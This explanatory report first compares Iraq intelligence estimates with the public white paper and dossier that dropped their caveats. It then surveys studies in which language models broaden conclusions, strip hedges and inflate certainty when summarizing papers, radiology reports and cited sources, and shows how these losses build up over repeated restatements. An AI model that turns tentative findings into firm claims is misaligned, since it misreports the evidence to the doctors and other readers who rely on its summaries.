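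The white paper also dropped a condition. It added to a sentence about biological weapons that Iraq could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", but omitted the estimate's separate passage on when Iraq would attempt such attacks. According to that passage, Iraq would do so if it feared an imminent or unavoidable attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge.

Counting hedges would have missed one of the changes. The estimate said "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents. The white paper stated as fact that production had begun, "probably including" those four. The doubt had shifted from whether Iraq was making chemical agents to which ones it was making.

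The official in charge of the white paper, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, told the committee that he removed "we" for reasons of style. He did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name, and if it did not, "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything below it was an assessment. A note he wrote in May 2002, months before the estimate existed, supports his account. It asked the drafter to avoid the first person and called this a "non-substantive suggestion".

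But a writer can remove "we" and still express uncertainty. The committee pointed to a 1998 white paper on Iraq that used the word only once but contained phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". Whatever the official's reasons, the committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

Secrecy explains other omissions. The Department of Energy, whose staff were the government's nuclear experts, thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for its nuclear programme. The white paper mentioned that "some" specialists believed this but did not name the department. Officials told the committee that they kept disagreements between agencies out of public papers because Iraq might learn from them which cover story would be believable.

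### The British dossier

The British government's own dossier, published in September 2002, drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who assess intelligence for ministers. That March, the JIC had called its intelligence on Iraq "sporadic and patchy". *What the Butler said* (Pullinger, 2004) contrasts this with Prime Minister Tony Blair's description of it as "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

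A Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler published the official inquiry's report, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, in 2004. It started from the JIC's assessments and obtained a full list of the underlying intelligence, including reports that the agencies had rejected. In a conclusion quoted by the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, the committee called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about the intelligence clear enough. It thought readers might have imagined "fuller and firmer intelligence" than the government had.

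For example, the JIC was unsure how much of the nerve agents sarin and VX Iraq could make, because it was unsure how large Iraq's stocks of the ingredients were. The dossier did not explicitly mention this uncertainty. Its opening chapter discussed the role of intelligence, but Butler's committee thought the chapter's language might have hidden the limits of the evidence instead of explaining them. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the committee also criticised the dossier for including, without clarification, the claim that Iraq could deploy its weapons within 45 minutes.

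Butler's committee found that the dossier's judgments went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them, and that there was "no deliberate attempt" to mislead, as the security think tank BASIC reports. But Salon (2004) describes the dossier as designed to sway a sceptical public, and reports Butler's observation that the government benefited from having the JIC's name on it.

### Telling shortening, advocacy and updating apart

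Writers may drop a hedge to save space, to persuade readers or because new evidence has made it unnecessary. The Iraq papers show that hedges can also be dropped for reasons of style or secrecy. The resulting sentence may be the same in each case, so establishing why a hedge was dropped requires evidence beyond the sentence itself.

If new evidence justified a firmer claim, someone should be able to identify it, and it should be independent of what the writers already had. The white paper fails this test. Its key judgments were declassified from the estimate, and the committee's account mentions no new intelligence that would explain why "we judge" was dropped.

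The British case is harder to judge, because six months separate "sporadic and patchy" from the dossier, and some new intelligence could have arrived in that time. But according to The Independent's timeline, the JIC admitted by the end of August that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Comparing the dossier with the assessments behind it also provides stronger evidence than comparing it with the March wording, because new intelligence is much less likely to explain the differences.

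People who update honestly also become less certain when the evidence turns against them, which US analysts mostly did not do. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at an institute that the estimate had named as a suspected production site. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. The CIA also rejected international nuclear inspectors' finding that the aluminium tubes were consistent with Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets.

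Shortening a text should remove alarming details as well as reassuring ones. The sentence on chemical stockpiles fits this pattern because it lost both the admission that the agencies had little specific information and the claim that Iraq had added much of the stock in the last year. But the need for space does not explain the deletion of "we judge" from a sentence that otherwise stayed almost the same, or the added reference to the US homeland.

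Most of the changes in the white paper made Iraq look more threatening or the agencies more certain, as you would expect if the paper was written to persuade. Its origins also suggest that purpose. Officials requested it in May 2002, after a meeting at the White House, and Prados notes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft existed in July, before Congress had asked for the estimate. He concludes that the US and British governments were working together to build public support for an invasion.

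But people who already believe a claim may harden it without trying to persuade anyone. The Senate committee found that analysts shared a strong presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations in the estimate, although it left the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence to a later phase. Sir Richard Dearlove, who led Britain's Secret Intelligence Service at the time, later defended the dossier as what his service had believed when it came out. If so, that answers a charge of lying, but there was still not enough evidence to justify the firmer wording.

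The failure to find the weapons also cannot settle whether the wording was justified, since a properly hedged claim can turn out to be false. Senate committee staff therefore tried to finish analysing the prewar intelligence before considering what investigators found after the invasion, so that they could judge the wording by what analysts knew when they wrote it.

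## How often do language models drop qualifiers in one summary?

Language models drop or weaken qualifiers, often in a single summary, even though the person asking usually just wants a shorter text. Press offices and governments, by contrast, often have a reason to drop qualifiers because they want readers to accept a claim. The measured rates for language models run from about 2% to over 90%, depending heavily on the model, the task and the method of counting.

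### Broader conclusions than the paper's

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries written by language models contain broader conclusions than the original papers. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

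Two coders looked for three features that broaden a conclusion:

- It is a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It reports a result in the present tense.
- It recommends an action, as when a finding that a therapy helped patients becomes advice to prescribe it.

A conclusion with any of these features counted as generalized, and any other conclusion as restricted. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them. Agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

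One trial found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized the trial by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the three worst models, Llama 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. The range covers three prompts, and all the figures come from the 100 medical abstracts. Each figure is the number of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the number of abstracts with one. Because 20 of the abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion, only 80 could gain one, so the figures understate how often the models broadened a conclusion when they could.

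The case-by-case counts are easier to interpret. These come from a plain request for a summary:

| Model | Restricted abstracts that became generalized (of 80) | Generalized abstracts that became restricted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
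| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o broadened conclusions at a much higher rate than they narrowed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both at about the same rate, and it produced more broadened summaries than narrowed ones mainly because there were four times as many abstracts to broaden. The last column covers only 20 abstracts, so small differences there mean little.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted six of the ten models as significantly more likely than the abstracts to state a generalized conclusion. None of the three Claude models was among them. The six include ChatGPT-4.5, although its result (p = 0.047) does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set because they were running several tests.

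They also report that newer models tended to do worse. On the same medical abstracts, with the same plain request, the net increase in generalized conclusions rose from 31 percentage points for Llama 2 to 69 for Llama 3.3. For Claude it rose from −1 to 11 and then 20. For OpenAI's models it rose from 14 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 30 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 45 (ChatGPT-4o), then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5. DeepSeek, at 26, did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

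So three companies' models got worse between particular versions, and one of those companies then reversed the change. Another weakness of the comparison is that the older OpenAI and Claude models ran through a programming interface with known settings, while the newer ones ran on public chat websites whose settings the companies do not disclose.

### Compared with human experts

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with short ones that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain a generalized conclusion. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much more likely to contain one than the experts' summaries, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

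The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little more than twice the experts' share.

The combined figure also covers models with very different results. The paper's regression results convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Two thirds of the model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

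The experts also set a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices and marketing departments have stronger reasons to hype research than *Journal Watch* does. Three models broadened conclusions more than specialists writing for other specialists did, but the result doesn't show that they did so more than the average person who writes about science.

### Does a generic mislead readers?

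Some of the changes counted as overgeneralization look harmless. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" these irregular heartbeats. Apart from adding a hedge, the model changed only the tense. Readers of a two-sentence summary may well understand that the finding comes from one group of people and that the writer left out details to save space.

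Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be useful, but answer that the scientists may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. A reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether this was the reason. This is a good argument for calling the summary unfaithful, but it does not show that readers form a false belief.

That depends on whether readers supply the missing limits themselves. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". A third were generics, a third were in the past tense, and a third contained a hedge. Participants rated how credible each conclusion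 was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

Laypeople judged the generics to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. A scientist who assumes everyone will read a generic as shorthand for "in the people we studied" is likely to misjudge a lay audience. The researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose ratings were higher still.

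Participants saw each sentence alone, but a good summary may mention the sample a line earlier. The objection is therefore strongest when the rest of the summary makes the limits clear. It is also stronger for the coffee trial than for dulaglutide, because a doctor could act on the claim that a drug is "effective and safe".

### Changes in certainty

The broadened conclusions often contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so the count of generics is a poor measure of certainty. Belem and colleagues measured certainty directly, using a model that compares how certain two texts sound. They used 397 single-sentence findings from science papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for wording that indicated the radiologist's certainty.

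Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. Most of the five were small versions that companies offer as cheaper and faster.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that changed the certainty of the source. The last two columns give the ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Average | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
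|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38 | 44 | 26 | 13 | 30 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 58 | 31 | 18 | 38 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 75 | 29 | 20 | 43 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 | 75 | 24 | 27 | 47 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 69 | 38 | 26 | 49 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In one of the X-ray reports, a radiologist noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and named chronic lung disease as one possible explanation. Qwen3's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

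Most of the models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it. But GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama 3.3 decreased certainty more often than it increased it on the radiology sentences.

The lowest rates, such as GPT-5.4-nano's 13% for simplified radiology, may be mostly noise, since people often disagree about small differences in certainty. The much higher rates for the scientific findings are harder to explain this way.

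Models might also increase certainty more often than they decrease it simply because a heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty source sentences. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano increased certainty in 50–75% of the low-certainty sentences. The models decreased it in 20–50% of the high-certainty ones. So most models were more likely to make a tentative claim more certain than to make a firm claim less certain.

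The models changed a finding's certainty more often when they rewrote it as news than when they paraphrased it. Claude and Gemini tended to open with phrases like "Researchers have" and to use strong verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the paper's own "We find". By the same judge's ratings, people who wrote news texts about these findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, against 44–75% for the models, so the style of science journalism probably doesn't fully explain the models' changes.

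This comparison suggests that the models dropped qualifiers more often than science news does on average, but it was not controlled. The models were asked to rewrite a single sentence, whereas the journalists had more context and their own editorial aims.

Llama 3.3 70B was the worst of the ten models in the test of generalized conclusions, where it broadened 89% of the restricted abstracts. Yet on single sentences it had no overall tendency to increase certainty. The texts and tasks were different, but the contrast shows that a low rate of certainty inflation does not prove that a model keeps scope limits.

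### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the companies. For each field, they used the task that had changed certainty more often, which was news rewriting for the scientific findings and paraphrasing for the radiology sentences. The table shows the percentage of outputs that increased certainty and the percentage that decreased it, with each company's models listed from smallest to largest.

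| Model | News: increased | News: decreased | Radiology: increased | Radiology: decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23 | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 24 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

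The larger Claude model did better with news, where the total fell from 75% to 56%. The larger Gemini model did slightly better, and the larger GPT model did no better. The models differed even more in the direction of their changes. When rewriting findings as news, GPT-5.4 made them less certain twice as often as more certain, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made them more certain more than twice as often as less certain. A user cannot assume that a larger model will preserve certainty, or that its errors will all be exaggerations.

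GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest total on both tasks, but it was also the judge and may have been lenient towards its own wording. This is less of a concern because Belem and colleagues found that an older classifier, unrelated to GPT, ranked the three GPT models in the same order.

### Whole documents

Summaries usually cover more than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues also tested the original five models on 500 academic abstracts and 800 full sets of X-ray findings. They matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output and compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts and in 2% to 5% of the matched sentences from the X-ray findings.

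These rates are lower than for single sentences, but most of the changes in the abstracts increased certainty. Increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Even GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, which had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single scientific sentences, raised it more than three times as often as they lowered it.

A modest rate per claim can still affect most summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of 21% of the matched claims. If a summary contains four claims and each has a 21% chance of becoming more certain, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

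$$1 - 0.79^4 \approx 0.61.$$

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could well be lower.

The matched claims also exclude any limitation that a model removed by deleting the whole sentence. The whole-document method has also not yet been fully checked against human judgments, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates.

### Reports that combine many sources

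People increasingly ask for a report on a question instead of a summary of one text. A research agent then searches the web and writes up what the documents show, with citations. The documents may disagree, or each may apply only under certain conditions, so a conclusion in the report often can't be compared with a single source sentence.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence at least partly supports it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

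Their scoring method, SmoothScore, uses language models throughout. It first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one agent looks for supporting evidence in every document the report cites, and a second agent searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The method then groups the evidence by topic, and a judge rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

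Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four existing datasets. Four of the systems were general models with web search: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu. Adding up the results from the four datasets gives these shares:

| System | Conclusions scored | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
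|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 814 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 824 | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 839 | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 819 | 56% | 6% |
| QUEST | 759 | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 777 | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 842 | 91% | 33% |

In a typical case, a report stated as a general rule that one family of image-recognition models needs substantially fewer parameters than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting (fitting the training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The cited papers supported an advantage only in particular comparisons. They also showed that these models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals, and can overfit more when training data are scarce.

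Smoothing was more pronounced when the agents were asked which of two approaches looked more promising. That question presupposes a winner, and the agents dropped important qualifications to justify their choice.

The absolute rates are uncertain. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge matched one of them 56% of the time, about as often as the two people matched each other. But that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more, so many of the conclusions counted as materially smoothed are borderline.

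The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable, since the same judge scored them all. One possible bias is that Gemini cited roughly two to five times as many documents as the GPT-5.6 systems, which gave the second agent more places to look for a qualification. However, among reports by the same system, Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the number of documents cited and the score, so the number of documents is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

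An agent can also leave out a qualifier because it never read the passage containing it, which is a failure of research more than of summarizing. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were short extracts.

To separate the two, Singha Roy and colleagues gave these two models the full text of the documents they had cited and had them write the reports again. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Most of the smoothing therefore remained even when the models had the missing qualifiers in their input.

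### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If language models tend to remove hedges and scientists use these models to write and edit, hedges may be growing rarer in the scientific literature. Jang, Lee and Choi looked for this decline in *SciZoom* (2026), using 44,946 papers from four leading machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. They split the papers at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and counted words in the abstracts.

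The combined rate of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed (9.29 against 9.25 per 1,000 words). Hedges also fell within single conferences, by 31.1% for NeurIPS and 20.7% for ICLR, so a changing mix of conferences does not explain the drop.

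Jang and colleagues argue that if researchers themselves had come to favor bolder writing, assertive words should have increased as hedges declined. They think the pattern fits language models "stripping" caution from the text. But researchers could have started to hedge less without using more assertive words, and the study did not identify which abstracts involved a language model.

Jang and colleagues also limit the claim to machine learning and language processing, and they did not adjust for changes in the topics or length of papers. They acknowledge that people took up language models gradually, but their analysis treats November 2022 as a sharp boundary. A comparison of two periods cannot show whether hedging was already declining before November 2022. And since there is no earlier draft to compare with each abstract, the evidence may not have called for the missing hedges.

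### How far the 2025 results still apply

All the rates for broadened conclusions come from models available by March 2025, a month before Peters and Chin-Yee published the paper. The 26–73% range, the comparison with medical experts and the finding that newer models did worse therefore describe models that newer versions have since replaced. The measurements of certainty cover models from 2025 or earlier (Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and from 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Of these studies, only the one on smoothing includes models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5.

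The three sets of results measure different things, so they cannot be joined into a trend. They show that the problem has persisted in some form in recent models, and that a model's reputation for careful summaries may not carry over to new versions or other tasks. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science because it had stayed closest to the original texts. In the 2026 test of research reports, Singha Roy and colleagues found material smoothing about twice as often in the two Claude models as in the two versions of GPT-5.6.

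## Does the loss grow with each restatement?

The rates so far describe a single restatement, but a claim often goes through several, as when a language model summarizes a news story based on a press release. A series like this is a chain if each writer sees only the previous version. Suppose a model makes 20% of sentences sound more certain the first time it paraphrases them. By the fifth paraphrase, it might have done the same to most of the others, or it might have changed almost nothing more.

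### A simple model of a chain

Imagine a text with many claims, of which a share $h_0$ carry a hedge. At each restatement, a claim with a hedge loses it with probability $a$, and a claim without one gains one with probability $b$. After the first step, the hedged share is

$$h_1 = (1-a)h_0 + b(1-h_0).$$

The first term counts the hedges that survived, and the second counts the ones the writer added. Applying the same rule $n$ times gives

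$$h_n = h^* + (h_0 - h^*)(1-a-b)^n, \qquad h^* = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Here $h^*$ is the hedged share at which writers add as many hedges as they remove. The text starts $h_0 - h^*$ away from that level, and each step multiplies the distance by $1-a-b$. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, for example, the hedged share moves towards 20%, and each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance.

If nobody ever adds a hedge, $b = 0$ and the formula shrinks to

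$$h_n = h_0(1-a)^n.$$

Every hedge then disappears eventually. Half of them are lost after $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-a)$ steps (the half-life), which is about three steps if $a = 0.2$ and exactly one if $a = 0.5$.

When a text starts with many hedges, the total loss grows with each restatement, but each restatement removes fewer hedges than the one before because fewer are left. A flattening curve is therefore evidence against the model only if it flattens earlier than the model predicts.

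A hedge added later may also not restore the one that was lost. A writer who sees only an unhedged claim can add "may" out of general caution, but cannot know whether the source had a hedge there. The share of claims that are hedged can therefore stay the same while the hedges end up on the wrong claims.

### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had each of their five original models paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, making chains of five paraphrases. Their judge compared each paraphrase with the original sentence, so each result measures the total change up to that point in the chain.

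For the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. The share of sentences that sounded more certain than the source and the share that sounded less certain both jumped, then stayed roughly level.

For the chest X-ray sentences, by contrast, the share that sounded more certain than the source rose by another 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it went from 20% to 40%. The share that sounded less certain barely changed, and for every model except Llama 3.3 it stayed below 15%. A rise this one-sided is unlikely to be only noise in the judge's ratings.

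In one chain, a report that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present", and then that they "are present".

The simple model can be tested on the figures for Claude. Let $h$ be the share of sentences that Claude has not yet made more certain, so that $h_0 = 1$. The first paraphrase gives $a = 0.2$. If Claude never reverses an increase, the share that sounds more certain after five paraphrases should be

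$$1 - (1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The actual figure was 40%, so losses do accumulate, but much more slowly than a constant 20% per step would imply.

One possible explanation is that Claude sometimes restores the lost caution. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the share that sounds more certain levels off at $a/(a+b) = 0.4$, and after five steps it is

$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.5^5) \approx 0.39.$$

Another possibility is that only some sentences are vulnerable. Suppose 40% of sentences each have a 50% chance of becoming more certain at every step and then stay that way, while the other 60% never change. The share that has become more certain after $n$ steps is again $0.4 \times (1 - 0.5^n)$.

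| Share that sounds more certain after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Chance that an increase is reversed at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss, no restoration | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% | 0 |
| Loss with restoration | 20% | 30% | 35% | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Only 40% vulnerable | 20% | 30% | 35% | 38% | 39% | 0 |

The last two rows are the same at every step, so neither the figures for the first and fifth paraphrases nor the whole curve can distinguish the two explanations. Following individual sentences would distinguish them. If Claude restores caution, about three in ten of the sentences that have become more certain should lose the extra certainty at the next step.

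Belem and colleagues did follow individual X-ray sentences, for Claude and GPT-5.4-nano. Sentences that had become more certain than the source rarely went back. Sentences that had become less certain were not as stable, and some later became more certain than the source. This favours the second explanation, that some sentences are vulnerable and others are not.

The choice of sentences makes this plausible. Half of the 800 were selected because they sounded certain, and a sentence such as "The right lung is clear" has no hedge to lose. If only the other half could change, each would need a 40% chance of changing per step to match the loss at the first paraphrase, and 46% of all the sentences would have changed after five steps. That is still a little too high, which we would expect if some hedges are more easily lost than others. The most easily lost hedges tend to disappear first, so the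 average rate of loss falls even though the remaining hedges are no less likely to be lost than before.

Science sentences may level off sooner for the same reason, if nearly all the fragile ones change at the first step. Radiologists also hedge more: Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words in the X-ray sentences, against 1.54 in the scientific findings. A sentence with more of these expressions can become more certain in stages, as the one about the effusions did. But the two kinds of text differ in many other ways, and the researchers offer the difference in hedging only as one possible contributor.

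It may also matter that each model was rewriting its own work. The first paraphrase puts a scientist's sentence into the model's usual style, so later paraphrases may change less. If so, handing the text to a different model or a person could start the losses again. Suppose two models each make 40% of sentences more certain in the long run, and the sentences vulnerable to one are independent of those vulnerable to the other. A text that passes through both could then end up with $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of its sentences more certain. Real models probably tend to alter the same sentences, which would make the figure lower. None of these chains changed models partway, although text outside the laboratory often passes from one writer or system to another.

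The share of sentences that shift can also stay level while the shifts grow, because the counts don't measure the size of each shift. A sentence that becomes more certain a second time is still counted only once. When Belem and colleagues compared the full range of the judge's ratings after one rewrite and after five, the ratings had moved towards greater certainty in every task, including the scientific ones. A standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed high throughout, so it would probably not have revealed the change.

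### A hundred restatements

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran far longer chains, passing each text through 100 fresh copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy received only the previous output and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. They ran each chain 100 times.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, such as names, dates, sums of money, quotes and hedges, in one of their texts, an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. About two thirds of the details disappeared within the first 20 steps. The number remaining then stayed near nine, with an average of 8.8 (34%) surviving after 100 steps.

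Here too, a constant rate of loss fails. If a third of the details remain after 20 steps and the rate stays the same, the share left after 100 steps should be

$$(1/3)^5 \approx 0.004,$$

or about a tenth of one detail. Restoration cannot explain the difference this time, because a model that no longer sees the number of new jobs cannot recover it. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had the model rewrite the final text for a human reader, the average went from 8.7 details to 8.8. The details must have differed in how easily they were lost, and the separate results confirm this. The city's name survived in every chain, while quotes, percentages and hedges had half-lives of one to three steps.

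Hedges had a half-life of one step, so they had at best an even chance of surviving the first restatement. This is the most direct figure available for how fast hedges disappear from a chain, but it is based on two phrases. One is a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". The other, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities, reports her reservations and does not really make a claim less certain.

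Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the result as certainty inflation, meaning that the hedges vanish while the assertions they limited often persist. Their counts support this only weakly. Claims also had a half-life of one step, so they disappeared as fast as the hedges did. The prediction that the budget would likely rise was not among the three claims they tracked, so the counts don't show whether it survived without the "likely". If the model dropped the whole warning, readers lost an objection to the plan but were not told that the budget would certainly rise.

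Another of their texts gives better evidence about caveats. It described three views on how organizations should handle personal data, and stated that each "involves trade-offs" and none avoids all drawbacks. After 100 steps, only 59% of the versions still acknowledged this. Terms that express hedging or balance, such as "however" and "it depends", fell by 63% as a proportion of the text, so shortening alone does not explain this. Most of the drop came within the first 20 steps.

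### Overconfident texts get softer

A chain can also make a text less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive, and ran each through 100 chains. On a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The four most hedged texts rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the five most assertive fell by 1.3 to 2.6.

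In the simple model, both $a$ and $b$ are above zero, and the texts drift towards a level at which the two balance. This is compatible with the X-ray results, where certainty mostly rose, because the assertive texts were far more assertive than a radiology report. The most extreme called weight loss "a biological certainty" and doubt about it "pure delusion", which almost any editor would tone down. Doctors and scientists mostly need to protect hedged text, and in both studies repeated rewriting made such text firmer.

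The level of 4.4 is probably not a general default. All ten texts concern one topic, and they differ in more than tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara say the texts have identical factual content, but the most extreme one also claims that sweeteners have removed the need for sugar "entirely". The model may have been correcting claims it treated as false, and restatements of a text about gravity might settle at a different level.

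Still, the convergence destroys information even where the final wording sounds reasonable. Texts that started out assertive finished at an average of 4.54 and hedged ones at 4.29, so a reader of the last version could hardly tell whether its source had been speculating or claiming proof.

Ghafouri and Ferrara showed about 200 people either the original or the final restated versions of a hedged text and an assertive one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the confidence of the restated hedged text as more appropriate than that of the original (4.74 against 3.72), and they found both restated texts more credible than the originals. The originals were deliberately extreme, so a preference for more moderate versions is unsurprising. The participants also could not judge how much confidence the evidence deserved.

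These results all come from one model with one instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara expect other models to behave similarly, but they did not test any. The instruction matters in particular because it asks for "the important parts", so each copy involves selection. A hundred rounds of selection will probably remove more than the same number of rounds of careful paraphrase, and omitting a councilman's "likely" from a story about libraries can be a reasonable selection. Other experiments with chains of language models do not show whether these results generalize, because they measure different things. For example, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tracks factual drift when models translate a text back and forth.

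### Repetition or shortening?

The library article also shrank to about 50 words. A single 50-word summary would have lost many of the same details, so the chain alone does not show how much of the loss came from repetition.

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, ran an experiment with people that separated the effect of repeated restatement from the effect of limited space. Their motivating example is a trial that tested a diet lower in fat and higher in fruit, vegetables and grains in women aged 50 to 79, and found little effect on certain diseases. After a series of press releases and news stories, most of the coverage reported that food had little to do with health, omitting the age group, the sex and the particular diet. But nobody can reconstruct what each reporter had read, or tell whether a reporter with the full paper and the same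 few lines to fill would have done better.

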